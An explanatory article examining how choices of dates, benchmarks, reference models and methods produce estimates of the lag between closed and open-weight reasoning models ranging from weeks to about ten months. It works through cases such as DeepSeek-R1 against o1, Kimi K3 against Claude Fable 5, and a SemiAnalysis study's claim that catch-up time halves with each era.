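# How measurement choices change estimates of the lag between closed and open-weight reasoning models

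## What the lag is and how it is calculated

The lag between closed and open-weight AI models is the time between a closed model reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model reaching the same level. It is the usual measure of how far models that anyone can download trail those that companies sell as a service. Buyers care about the lag because open models tend to be cheaper. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the price of the best open model at 60% of the closed leader's. Governments care too, and in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) expects the scores behind such comparisons to keep informing policy despite their faults. Yet estimates of the lag from 2025 and 2026 range from about two months to about ten.

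### Closed, open-weight and reasoning models

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that its developer sets during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use the model only through an app or an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another) run by the developer or a partner. OpenAI released its closed model o1-preview in both ways on 12 September 2024 (OpenAI, 2024).

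An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever its licence permits. DeepSeek (2025) released the weights of DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Other developers attach stricter terms, and some forbid commercial use.

"Open source" is a stronger claim than "open-weight", although many people use the two terms interchangeably (DeepSeek's notice called R1 "fully open-source"). Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none came with the account of its training data that the definition requires. The same company can also release both open-weight and closed models. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, while Alibaba, which has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, offers Qwen3-Max only through an API.

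Both o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* defines these as models that produce an intermediate trace of step-by-step work before they answer. DeepSeek trained R1 to do this largely on mathematics and programming problems, where software can check an answer and return a reward of one or zero. The method helps most on hard problems. OpenAI reported that on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, its earlier model GPT-4o scored 13% and a reasoning model of the o1 series scored 83%.

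The intermediate steps take computing time, and users can often choose how much by setting the reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, lists up to six levels, from "none" to "xhigh". Depending on the problem, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens (fragments of text), which the user pays for but does not see. More effort generally improves the answers, at least up to a point, so a single set of weights can have several scores.

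### Benchmarks and indexes

Those scores come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, which lets people compare models by score. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which someone builds a test that separates the current models, developers push their scores up until the test saturates, and everyone then stops caring about it. A single benchmark therefore rarely covers more than part of the competition between closed and open models.

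Composite indexes are one way around this. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has a similar scale, the Progress Index. Its *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate from item response theory, a family of statistical methods that jointly estimate the difficulty of test items and the ability of test-takers. Both scales use arbitrary units, so a point has meaning only within its own index. On the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

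Reasoning effort also affects these scores. In the scores Epoch AI published in October 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini had 140.4 at high effort and 138.5 at medium.

### The closed frontier and the formula

The closed frontier on a given date is the highest score that any eligible closed model released by then has reached. It stays flat until a model sets a new record, then jumps to that model's score. In the ECI data that Epoch AI published in September 2026, o1-mini set a record of 136.6 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's full o1 raised it to 142.7 on 17 December, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 144.6 at the end of March 2025, and o3 to 147.1 in mid-April. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, didn't change the frontier because its score of 141.8 was below o1's.

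To find the lag of an open-weight model, take its release date D and its score S. Then look along the staircase for T, the first date on which a closed model scored at least S. The lag is the difference:

lag = D − T

For DeepSeek-R1, D is 20 January 2025. On the Progress Index, T is 12 September 2024, the day o1-preview was released. The lag is therefore 130 days. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the same figure for R1.

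The words "at least" in the definition of T matter because two models almost never have exactly the same score. The closed model that supplies T may score well above S, as long as no earlier closed model had reached S.

The formula also works only for levels that an open-weight model has already reached, because it matches an existing open-weight model to an earlier closed model of the same level. On 3 December 2026, according to Raschka, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337. Nobody can yet calculate a lag for the level of 368. "The current lag" therefore means the time since closed models reached the level that open-weight models have reached now, which may be a poor guide to how long the next catch-up will take.

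### Lag and score gap

The score gap that day was 31 points (368 minus 337). The open-weight records also form a staircase, usually below and to the right of the closed one. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two staircases at a given score, in days or months, and the score gap is the vertical distance on a given date, in points.

Score gaps are hard to compare across indexes. On 1 September 2026, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a separate composite from the Progress Index) and five points behind on the ECI. The lag is measured in months, which are the same unit on every index, and this is a good reason to prefer it to the score gap.

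How many months of lag a score gap represents depends on how fast the closed frontier was rising. If the frontier rises steadily by r points a year, a gap of G points corresponds to a lag of roughly G ÷ r years. Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier rose by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. A 7-point gap would mean a lag of about 14 months at the older pace and 6 months at the newer one.

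Real staircases are less regular than that. Here is the formula applied to three open-weight models, using Epoch AI's scores of September 2026:

| Open-weight model | Release date | ECI score | First closed model at that level | Lag | Closed frontier on release date | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | 124.6 | GPT-4 (14 March 2023) | 420 days | 127.6 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 (17 December 2024) | 34 days | 142.7 | 3.0 |
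| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 173 days | 155.1 | 6.9 |

DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-R1 were each three points below the closed frontier when they came out, but DeepSeek-V2's lag was twelve times as long. The frontier had barely moved in the year before DeepSeek-V2, from 126.2 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 127.6 in April 2024. DeepSeek-V2 scored just below GPT-4, so it was close to the frontier in points but almost fourteen months behind in time. R1 came out a month after o1 had raised the record by six points, and it scored between the old record and the new one. Kimi K2.5 had more than twice DeepSeek-V2's score gap but less than half its lag. When progress is slow, a small score gap can take a long time to close, so a reader who knows only the gap or only the lag can badly misjudge the other.

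The table also lists a lag of 34 days for R1, compared with 130 on the Progress Index. The release dates and formula are the same, but R1's rank differs. On the ECI, R1 scored above both reasoning models that OpenAI released in September 2024, so it has to be matched with the full o1, released that December. On the Progress Index, a September model had already reached R1's level.

Cloutier and colleagues get a third estimate for the same episode, eight and a half months. They started with o1 and measured how long it took an open-weight model to match it. On their own set of benchmarks, R1 scored 12.1 points below o1, and the gap closed only with an updated R1 in May 2025.

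### The published estimates

Disagreements this large are common in the published figures. Two more sources belong in the comparison. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online chart, tracks each open-weight record on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. A separate comparison from 2026 covers 17 benchmarks, including nine public ones and eight private ones whose questions outsiders cannot see.

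| Estimate | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Lambert | February 2026 | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Comparison across 17 benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months (public), 8–10 months (private) |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
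| Raschka | December 2026 | 64 and 93 days |

Estimates differ partly because the lag itself changes as models come out. The chart in *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows a lag of 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. Epoch AI found that the gap vanished at times. For example, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was on a par with the best closed model until o1-mini appeared.

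But timing cannot account for all of it. The comparison across 17 benchmarks has two answers for the same moment, one nearly double the other. Raschka's 64 and 93 days both describe Kimi K3.1 Pro against the same closed model, the first on the day its weights came out and the second on 3 December. And R1 has lags of 34 and 130 days on two indexes that both set out to measure general capability. An estimator has to settle at least seven things before a figure comes out, and each of them can move it:

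1. Which dates to count between. A developer may announce a model, open it to users and publish its weights on three different days.
2. Which closed and open-weight models are eligible, and at what reasoning effort. The difference of 1.9 points between o3-mini's two settings is worth about seven weeks at a pace of 14 points a year.
3. Which benchmark or index supplies the scores.
4. What counts as a match. The formula above demands a score at least as high as the closed model's, but an estimator can also accept one that is lower by no more than the margin of error.
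5. Whether the figure describes one model on its release day, the same model some weeks later, or an average over many days.
6. Whether to time individual models at all. The threshold method, which the formula expresses, counts from the first closed model to reach a score to the first open-weight model to do so. The curve-shift method fits a trend to each group and measures the distance in time between the trends.
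7. Whether cost matters. An open-weight model may reach a closed model's score only by spending far more on each task, and an estimator can refuse to count that as catching up.

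## Which dates to count between

The formula for the lag uses one date from each model, but a model can have half a dozen. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service eleven days before it released the weights. Counting from the earliest closed date to the latest open date will give a much longer lag than counting from the latest closed date to the earliest open date, even if every score is the same.

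### The dates a model can have

The end of training is the earliest candidate date, but developers seldom publish it, and they may start using a model before then. According to Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation (speeding up the low-level programs that run on AI chips) late in K3's development.

The developer may then announce the model and its scores without giving anyone access. It may next release the model to selected users, and only later to everyone. General availability is the day anyone can sign up, but there can be two such dates if an app opens before an API. Epoch AI has a separate category, "Hosted access (no API)", for models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Outsiders find these models harder to score because putting hundreds of test questions through a chat window is slow.

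Open-weight models have one more date, the day the weights become available for download. By then, the developer is often already selling access to the model on its own servers, as a closed developer does.

The order of these events can vary. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, tested a model anonymously as "Ox Alpha" before identifying it as its own. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that the name and the weights came out on the same day. The choice of date doesn't affect the 130-day gap between o1-preview and R1 on the Progress Index, because OpenAI opened o1-preview to users on the day it announced the model, and DeepSeek launched R1 with its weights.

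### What each pair of dates measures

Which dates are right depends on what the reader wants to know. These are the pairs that answer the most common questions:

| Question | Count from (closed model) | Count to (open-weight model) |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead are the laboratories that build closed models? | End of training | End of training |
| How long do customers wait for a rival service at the same level? | General availability | Hosted service |
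| How long until other organisations can run a model of that level themselves? | General availability | Download of weights |
| How long do defenders have before a dangerous ability is out for good? | First access for selected users | Download of weights |

The last two rows end with the release of the weights because a developer can restrict a hosted service at any time but can't take back weights that others have downloaded. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3, because demand had outgrown its computing capacity. Once the weights are out, other companies can host the model and keep it running whatever its developer decides.

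Few individuals can run a model of this size. The K3 files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and Moonshot recommends running them on 64 or more AI chips. The download date therefore marks when well-equipped organisations gain control of a copy.

Raschka's lags of 64 and 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro imply that its weights came out on 4 November 2026, while TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) is dated 5 November. Similarly, Scientific American dates the launch of K3 to 17 July, while other reports give 16 July. Time zones may explain some of these differences, and a day makes little difference to a lag of several months.

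### The two dates of o3

Epoch AI's table lists o3 with a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. Counting from the earlier date adds 117 days to any lag that starts from o3.

Kimi K2.5 came out on 27 January 2026 and scores slightly above o3 on the ECI (148.2 against 147.3 in Epoch AI's data from earlier in 2026). Its lag behind o3 is 286 days (about nine months) counted from o3's release, or 403 days (about thirteen months) counted from o3's announcement. The difference is about as large as the four-month average lag that Epoch AI reported for 2026.

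An early date is fair only if the early model had the score in question, and for o3 there is good evidence of this. At OpenAI's invitation, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds reasoning benchmarks, tested a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the preview scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

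The model that customers received in April did far worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. The medium score counts seven missing answers out of 100 as wrong. At high effort, the model returned only 37 answers, too few for ARC Prize to put a score on its leaderboard.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the preview and the released o3 were different models. The preview handled only text, while the released o3 also accepted images. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products, and it offered customers less computation than the preview had used. OpenAI had also trained the preview on puzzles from the benchmark's public training set, but said it had not used that set directly for the released model.

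A second benchmark shows a similar drop, although the evidence is weaker. In December OpenAI reported that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI tested the released model in April and got about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* points out that FrontierMath had also changed in the meantime, so the change in the model may not explain the whole difference.

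It is safest to take the date and the score from the same version of a model. Epoch AI's score of 147.3 is for a version with 16 April 2025 in its name, so it goes with the April date. To count from December, an estimator would need an ECI score for the preview, which outsiders could test only by arrangement with OpenAI.

On ARC-AGI-1, the o3 preview has its own score, so its date of 20 December 2024 is a legitimate one to count from. If an open-weight model scored 60%, the first closed model at that level would be the o3 preview, provided previews are eligible. If only released models are eligible, the released o3 doesn't qualify because its best leaderboard score was 53%. The lag must then be counted from a later closed model, which makes it shorter.

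Epoch AI's publication dates can also mislead because they don't always refer to the version that was scored. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o is dated 13 May 2024, when the first GPT-4o came out, 191 days before the November version. In the October 2025 table, the May 2025 update of R1 likewise has the original R1's January date. Anyone who used that date would credit open developers with the better score 128 days too early.

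Many models have the same publication and release dates, and for others the difference is small. The full o1 has a publication date of 5 December 2024 and a release date of 17 December. R1's lag behind it on the ECI is 34 days from the release date and would be 46 from the publication date. The 12-day difference increases the lag by about a third because the lag is so short.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

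Some closed models reach selected customers long before the public. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, a programme that brought together companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft to secure important software. The partners received a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic had not released the model publicly. The company said the model was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare.

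About 50 partners had access to Mythos Preview at first, and Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The public got Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, 63 days after the first partners got Mythos Preview. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, describes Fable 5 as the first widely released model from this more powerful tier.

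The count should start on 9 June if the question is about customers, because almost nobody could buy access before then. 7 April is a better start for a question about defenders, because the partners were using those months to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model, and how long they had depended on when one would appear with open weights.

As with o3, the early and late dates belong to different models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards, and that Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners as an upgrade to Mythos Preview. Anthropic never planned to make the preview generally available, according to a statement quoted in WaveSpeedAI's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview*. The April date should therefore go with the preview's scores, such as its 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified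 (a test of fixing problems in real software), and the June date with Fable 5's scores.

The June score is harder to interpret because of Fable 5's safeguards, which pass sensitive questions about cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Moonshot ran Fable 5 on a programming benchmark called SWE Marathon, these fallbacks occurred on 35% of the tasks, and Moonshot warned that they may have lowered the result. Mozilla notes that the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index also scores Fable 5 as a deployed system, fallbacks included. That is the right way to measure what the public can use, but it may understate what the underlying model can do.

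### From the end of training to release

Even 7 April is too late a date to count from when measuring the laboratories' own lead, because a model finishes training before it is released. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the release of Fable 5.

The second interval is rough because its starting date is an assumption and it begins with one model and ends with another. About 51 of the days fall before Mythos Preview reached its first partners and 63 after. Anthropic may have spent part of those 63 days on further training for Fable 5, which would not count as holding back a finished model.

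Cloutier and colleagues bring up these intervals to answer an objection. Open models have been catching up faster, but perhaps only because OpenAI and Anthropic now spend longer on safety tests than their Chinese rivals do. A little algebra shows what such delays do to the lag. If closed developers wait c days between training and release, and open developers wait o days, then

lag between ends of training = lag between releases + c − o

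If the releases were 120 days apart, the closed delay was 114 days and the open delay was, say, 30 days, the laboratories would be 204 days apart. Equal delays would cancel out.

Cloutier and colleagues reply that long delays are nothing new, since GPT-4's was even longer. This is a fair answer on the trend, because if closed delays have shrunk from 218 days to 114 and open delays have stayed the same, the lag between ends of training has fallen even faster than the lag between releases. But the size of the current lag is still in doubt, because a 114-day delay could hide much of the laboratories' lead. The reply also rests on two models, and neither is Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, from which they timed the most recent catch-up.

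### Weights that arrive late

Open-weight developers also have delays, and the last stage, between launching a model and releasing its weights, is public. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in its apps and through its API on 16 July 2026, and promised the weights by 27 July. Axios noted in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves until the weights were released. Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that the weights went up on Hugging Face on 27 July, eleven days after the launch.

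Z.ai had a different reason to wait. It presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had turned out better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Z.ai wanted to strengthen the safeguards first, missed its announced date, and published the weights on 28 August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the two weeks in between as a safety evaluation with vetted security partners.

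The two weeks between GLM-5.3's launch and the release of its weights can affect the estimated lag. On CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, Z.ai reported 84.5 for GLM-5.3 and 83.8 for Fable 5. The lag on this test, counted from Fable 5's general release, is 66 days to GLM-5.3's launch and 80 days to the release of its weights.

The longer figure is correct for a lag between closed and open-weight models, because a model isn't open-weight until people can download its weights. Mozilla's ranking of 1 September 2026 handles the problem well, with a separate category for "Weights promised, not shipped". Z.ai's missed date shows that a promise isn't enough. Anyone who counts to a hosted launch instead should call the result a lag in services and check later that the weights were released.

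### How far the dates can move one estimate

Kimi K3 and Fable 5 show the combined effect. Whether K3 matched Fable 5 at all depends on the test. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that K3 may score higher on their composite, while Moonshot's launch post puts K3 behind Fable 5 overall. If K3 does count as a match, the estimator can choose from six lags:

| Count from | To K3's hosted launch (16 July) | To K3's weights (27 July) |
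|---|---|---|
| Assumed end of Mythos training (15 February) | 151 days | 162 days |
| Mythos Preview for selected partners (7 April) | 100 days | 111 days |
| General release of Fable 5 (9 June) | 37 days | 48 days |

Counting from an earlier closed-model date lengthens the lag, and counting to an earlier open-model date shortens it. Depending on the dates chosen, the lag ranges from 37 to 162 days, a spread more than half as wide as that of the published estimates. Most of this spread comes from the choice of closed-model date, since those dates are almost four months apart.

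The upper two rows need more evidence than the bottom one. They hold only if the Mythos model of that date would have scored at least as high as K3 on the same test, and nobody outside Anthropic can check this for a model that had just finished training. The top row also counts from the end of training for a closed model to the public release of an open one. This overstates the closed laboratories' lead, because K3 had also finished training some time before July.

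### Models that outsiders never see

Public estimates can use only the models that outsiders know about and can score. Outsiders knew about Mythos Preview because Anthropic chose to announce it. Other closed models may stay inside a company for months unannounced, and some are never released.

Even an announced model may be of no use in estimating the lag. Epoch AI's table marks one system "Unreleased", an AI co-mathematician that Google DeepMind announced in May 2026. It has no ECI score, so it can't raise the closed frontier on that index, however capable it is.

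As a measure of what laboratories can do, every lag calculated from public dates tends to be too short on the closed side. If an unreleased closed model reached a score before the first public one did, the true lag began earlier and is longer. This bias does not affect the lag in what the public can use, which depends only on released models.

Unreleased models from open developers have the opposite effect. Moonshot was using an early version of K3 before the launch, so it had much of K3's ability before outsiders did. This head start is the o that offsets c in the formula above. The two cancel out only if they are equal, and the public record is too incomplete to show whether they are. For open models, it shows 11 days between launch and the release of weights for K3 and 14 for GLM-5.3, but not how long the developers held the finished models before launch. For closed models, it shows 63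 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, and the 51 days before that are assumed.

These few cases suggest that closed developers wait longer to release their models. Open developers' delays therefore probably offset only part of that wait, and the laboratories are probably further apart than the public lag implies. But K3 and GLM-5.3 could each have been finished weeks before anyone outside heard of them, in which case the true difference in waiting times could be small.

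A private model at Moonshot or Z.ai becomes an open-weight model only when its developer releases the weights, and the developer can still keep it closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max. Anyone who counts unreleased models is comparing companies, such as Anthropic and Moonshot, rather than closed and open-weight models, and should label the result that way.

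## Which closed and open models to compare

Even with the dates fixed, the lag depends on which closed model is used for comparison. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, could be compared with at least three. *How far behind is open-source AI?* pairs it with GPT-5.4, the first closed model to reach GLM-5.2's score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and gets a lag of 3.4 months. Cloutier and colleagues, using their own tests, found that GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. GLM-5.2 had not caught up with Claude Fable 5, which scored 60 on the Intelligence Index, so that lag was still growing.

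### Four closed references

The closed reference is the model whose release starts the count. Estimators define it in four main ways:

| Closed reference | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model from any laboratory | How long does the leader's level stay out of reach? | Fable 5 and GLM-5.2: no match yet |
| First closed model at the open-weight model's score | How old is the level that open-weight models have reached? | GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2: 3.4 months |
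| One laboratory's flagship | When could that laboratory's customers switch? | Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 on the ECI: 64 days |
| First closed model of a new kind | How long do open developers need to copy a breakthrough? | o1 and the May 2025 update of R1: 8.5 months |

The examples in the top two rows come from the same staircase, because the first closed model to reach any score sets a record, but they start from different scores. Open-weight models have seldom matched the leader's score yet, so most published estimates start from the open-weight model's score. For example, in May 2026 Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score on each day from 1 January to 28 May and looked back for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that model.

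One drawback is that a breakthrough barely changes such a lag at first. If closed models are already ahead of the best open-weight model, the lag on the day a new closed leader comes out is the same whether it is one point ahead or twenty.

Comparing open models with only one laboratory's closed models can make the lag much shorter. On the ECI, Kimi K2.5 is 173 days behind GPT-5. If only Anthropic's models are counted, it is 64 days behind Opus 4.5, and if only Google's are counted, it is 70 days behind Gemini 3 Pro. An Anthropic customer may well want the 64-day figure, but it doesn't show that open-weight models were two months behind closed ones. Dropping closed models from the comparison can never lengthen the lag, because the lag is counted from the first closed model to reach the open model's score.

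Kimi K3 came out soon after several closed models, so the gap between release dates depends on which one it is compared with. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 counts 7 days from GPT-5.6 Sol to K3's hosted launch, 37 from Fable 5 and 49 from Opus 4.8. The 7 days would be K3's lag only if K3 matched Sol and no earlier closed model had reached K3's level. scaling01 doubts that the benchmark results settle whether K3 matches Sol. The second condition fails on the Progress Index, where Raschka puts K3's lag at 95 days, counted to the release of its weights. That means a closed model had reached K3's level by 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

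The forum comment *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* has the same problem. It puts the gap at under two months because Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 54 on an Artificial Analysis index and Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 53. But the two releases were 74 days apart. On the ECI, K2.6 scored almost four points below Opus 4.6, and the first closed model at K2.6's level was Gemini 3 Pro, released 153 days before K2.6.

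### R1 and the first reasoning models

The count to R1's release on 20 January 2025 can start from o1-preview or from either date of the full o1:

| Closed reference | Date | Days until R1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 130 |
| o1, launch | 5 December 2024 | 46 |
| o1, API version | 17 December 2024 | 34 |

The bottom two rows differ by 12 days because they use different dates. Choosing between o1-preview and o1 changes the estimated lag far more. There is a case for using o1-preview because it was the first model of its kind, and for using o1 because it was the model R1 had to compete with in January.

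But the newer model, o1, gives a shorter lag only if R1 matched its score. If R1 scored lower, the 34 days are only the time between the two releases, because open-weight models had not yet reached o1's level and the lag was still growing.

On the ECI, R1 landed in between. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, o1-preview has 136.0, R1 139.9 and o1 142.8. Three different lags follow:

- R1 passed o1-preview's level 130 days after o1-preview came out.
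- The first closed model at R1's own level was o1, which gives the 34 days that the formula produces on this index.
- R1 never reached o1's level. The May 2025 update of R1 came close with 142.2, and an updated Qwen3 passed o1 with 145.8 on 25 July, 220 days after o1's API version.

The 34-day figure correctly measures only how long closed models had scored at or above 139.9 points. They had gone from three points below R1 to three points above it in a single step. The 220-day figure is the right one for how long OpenAI kept o1's abilities to itself.

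Other tests show an even longer lag. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Neither R1 nor the May update matched o1 on it, and no open-weight model had done so 11 months after the first closed reasoning models appeared, so the lag is at least 11 months.

### The SemiAnalysis study of three eras

The most thorough attempt to time breakthroughs is a study that Cloutier and colleagues published in August 2026 for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They argue that no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole history of language models, because benchmarks saturate. They also think the gap moves in cycles, in which a closed laboratory finds a new method and jumps ahead, then other developers work out what it did and catch up.

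They therefore divided the history into three eras and gave each its own tests:

- **Early scaling (2022–2024):** GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro, which consist mostly of school-level word problems, short programming tasks and simple questions.
- **Reasoning (2024–2025):** harder tests such as the AIME mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of obscure expert questions.
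- **Agentic (2025 onwards):** Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus, τ³-banking and DeepSWE, which cover long tasks in software engineering, online research and office work.

The researchers ran most of the tests themselves. They tested the open-weight models with the software, hardware and settings in use at release, which is a strength because later software can change a model's score. For the closed models, they used fixed versions from the developers' APIs. The remaining scores came from Artificial Analysis and from Datacurve, which runs the DeepSWE leaderboard.

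Each model's combined score is a plain average across benchmarks, with results scaled so that the best of the era is 100. In the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's Llama 2-70B, the first open-weight model to come near the frontier, scored 39.9. In the second, R1 scored 12.1 points below o1, the closed model that opened the era.

The drop from 35.8 points to 12.1 is not a reliable measure of progress, because the two figures use different tests and are normalised by different best results. Normalising can even change which model is ahead. Suppose a closed model scores 80 and 10 on two benchmarks and an open-weight model scores 70 and 15. If the best results of the era are 100 and 20, the normalised averages are 65 for the closed model and 72.5 for the open one, which puts the open model ahead. If a later model then scores 100 on the second benchmark, the averages become 45 and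 42.5, and the open model is behind again. A catch-up date from this method can therefore depend on models released later.

Here are the results:

| Era | Opening closed model | Open-weight model that passed it | Its score | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | 86 | about 20 months |
| Reasoning | o1 | R1-0528 (May 2025) | 78 | 8.5 months |
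| Agentic | Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 56.3 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic, alternative | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 72.4 | 6 months |

The 20 months run from 30 November 2022, which Epoch AI lists as the publication date of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each era and call the trend "remarkably consistent".

### Whether catch-up time really halves

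Three eras give only two ratios between successive lags. The lag fell 57% from 20 months to 8.5, then 44% from 8.5 to 4.8, so both falls are reasonably close to half. If the agentic era starts with GPT-5.2, the second fall is only 29%.

Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because most experts consider it the first model reliable enough for long tasks and date the era from it. This reason is sensible, but it doesn't come from their tests, on which GPT-5.2 scored higher. They admit that picking the leading models is subjective, and they published both results.

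The figure for the reasoning era has a more serious problem, because it matches o1-preview's release date but probably uses the full o1's score. Counting back 8.5 months from R1-0528's release on 28 May 2025 gives 12 September 2024, the day o1-preview came out. But according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired models, o1-preview left the API on 28 July 2025, a year before the study appeared, while the December version of o1 was due to stay until 23 October 2026. A shortfall of 12.1 points also fits the full o1 better, because R1 scored below o1 but above o1-preview on the ECI.

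The score may have come from an older Artificial Analysis run of o1-preview. But if it came from the full o1, the date and the score belong to different versions, and the count should start on 17 December. The reasoning era's catch-up time would then be 5.3 months, which is slightly longer than the next era's 4.8-month figure but shorter than its 6-month figure.

The first era has a similar weakness. The versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI still offered in August 2026 dated from November 2023 and January 2024, a year or more after the count starts. If the original version was weaker, an open-weight model may have passed it before Llama 3.1-405B did. On the ECI, Llama 3-70B passed the November 2023 version in April 2024, three months before Llama 3.1-405B came out.

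The choice of opening model also matters within an era. GPT-4o, the last leading closed model of the early era, came out in May 2024 and scored 95.5. Cloutier and colleagues count DeepSeek-V3 as matching it in December, about 7.5 months later, although V3 scored only 94.1. That lag is shorter than the 8.5 months they give for the following era. They could reply that GPT-4o wasn't a breakthrough, since OpenAI built it to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter. But then the halving applies only to the first model of each era, not to the lag in general.

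A quicker release cycle could also explain much of the fall in catch-up times, because the same number of releases now takes less time. In the same study, the average time between leading closed releases dropped from 213 days to 120 and then to 51. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals gives lags of 2.8, 2.2 and 2.9 releases. The last figure rises to 3.6 if GPT-5.2 is included in that era. By this measure, open developers have stayed two to four releases behind throughout.

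Estimates that don't single out the opening models show no halving either. Epoch AI's average lag was three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, the comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. These averages cover many levels of performance, so they can rise even while open developers copy breakthroughs faster.

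Open developers probably matched Opus 4.5 much sooner than they had matched GPT-3.5 Turbo, since the difference of about 15 months is too large for any of these objections to explain easily. The claim that the lag halves with each era, which would put the next catch-up at about 2.4 months, needs more evidence. If we use the release date of the full o1, the data fit a constant lag of about five months since 2024 just as well.

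### Rules for eligible models

After choosing a type of reference, anyone estimating the lag still has to decide which models can serve as that reference. A stricter rule for closed models can only shorten the lag, while a stricter rule for open-weight models can only lengthen the time they take to reach a given score, because it can exclude the first one that reached it.

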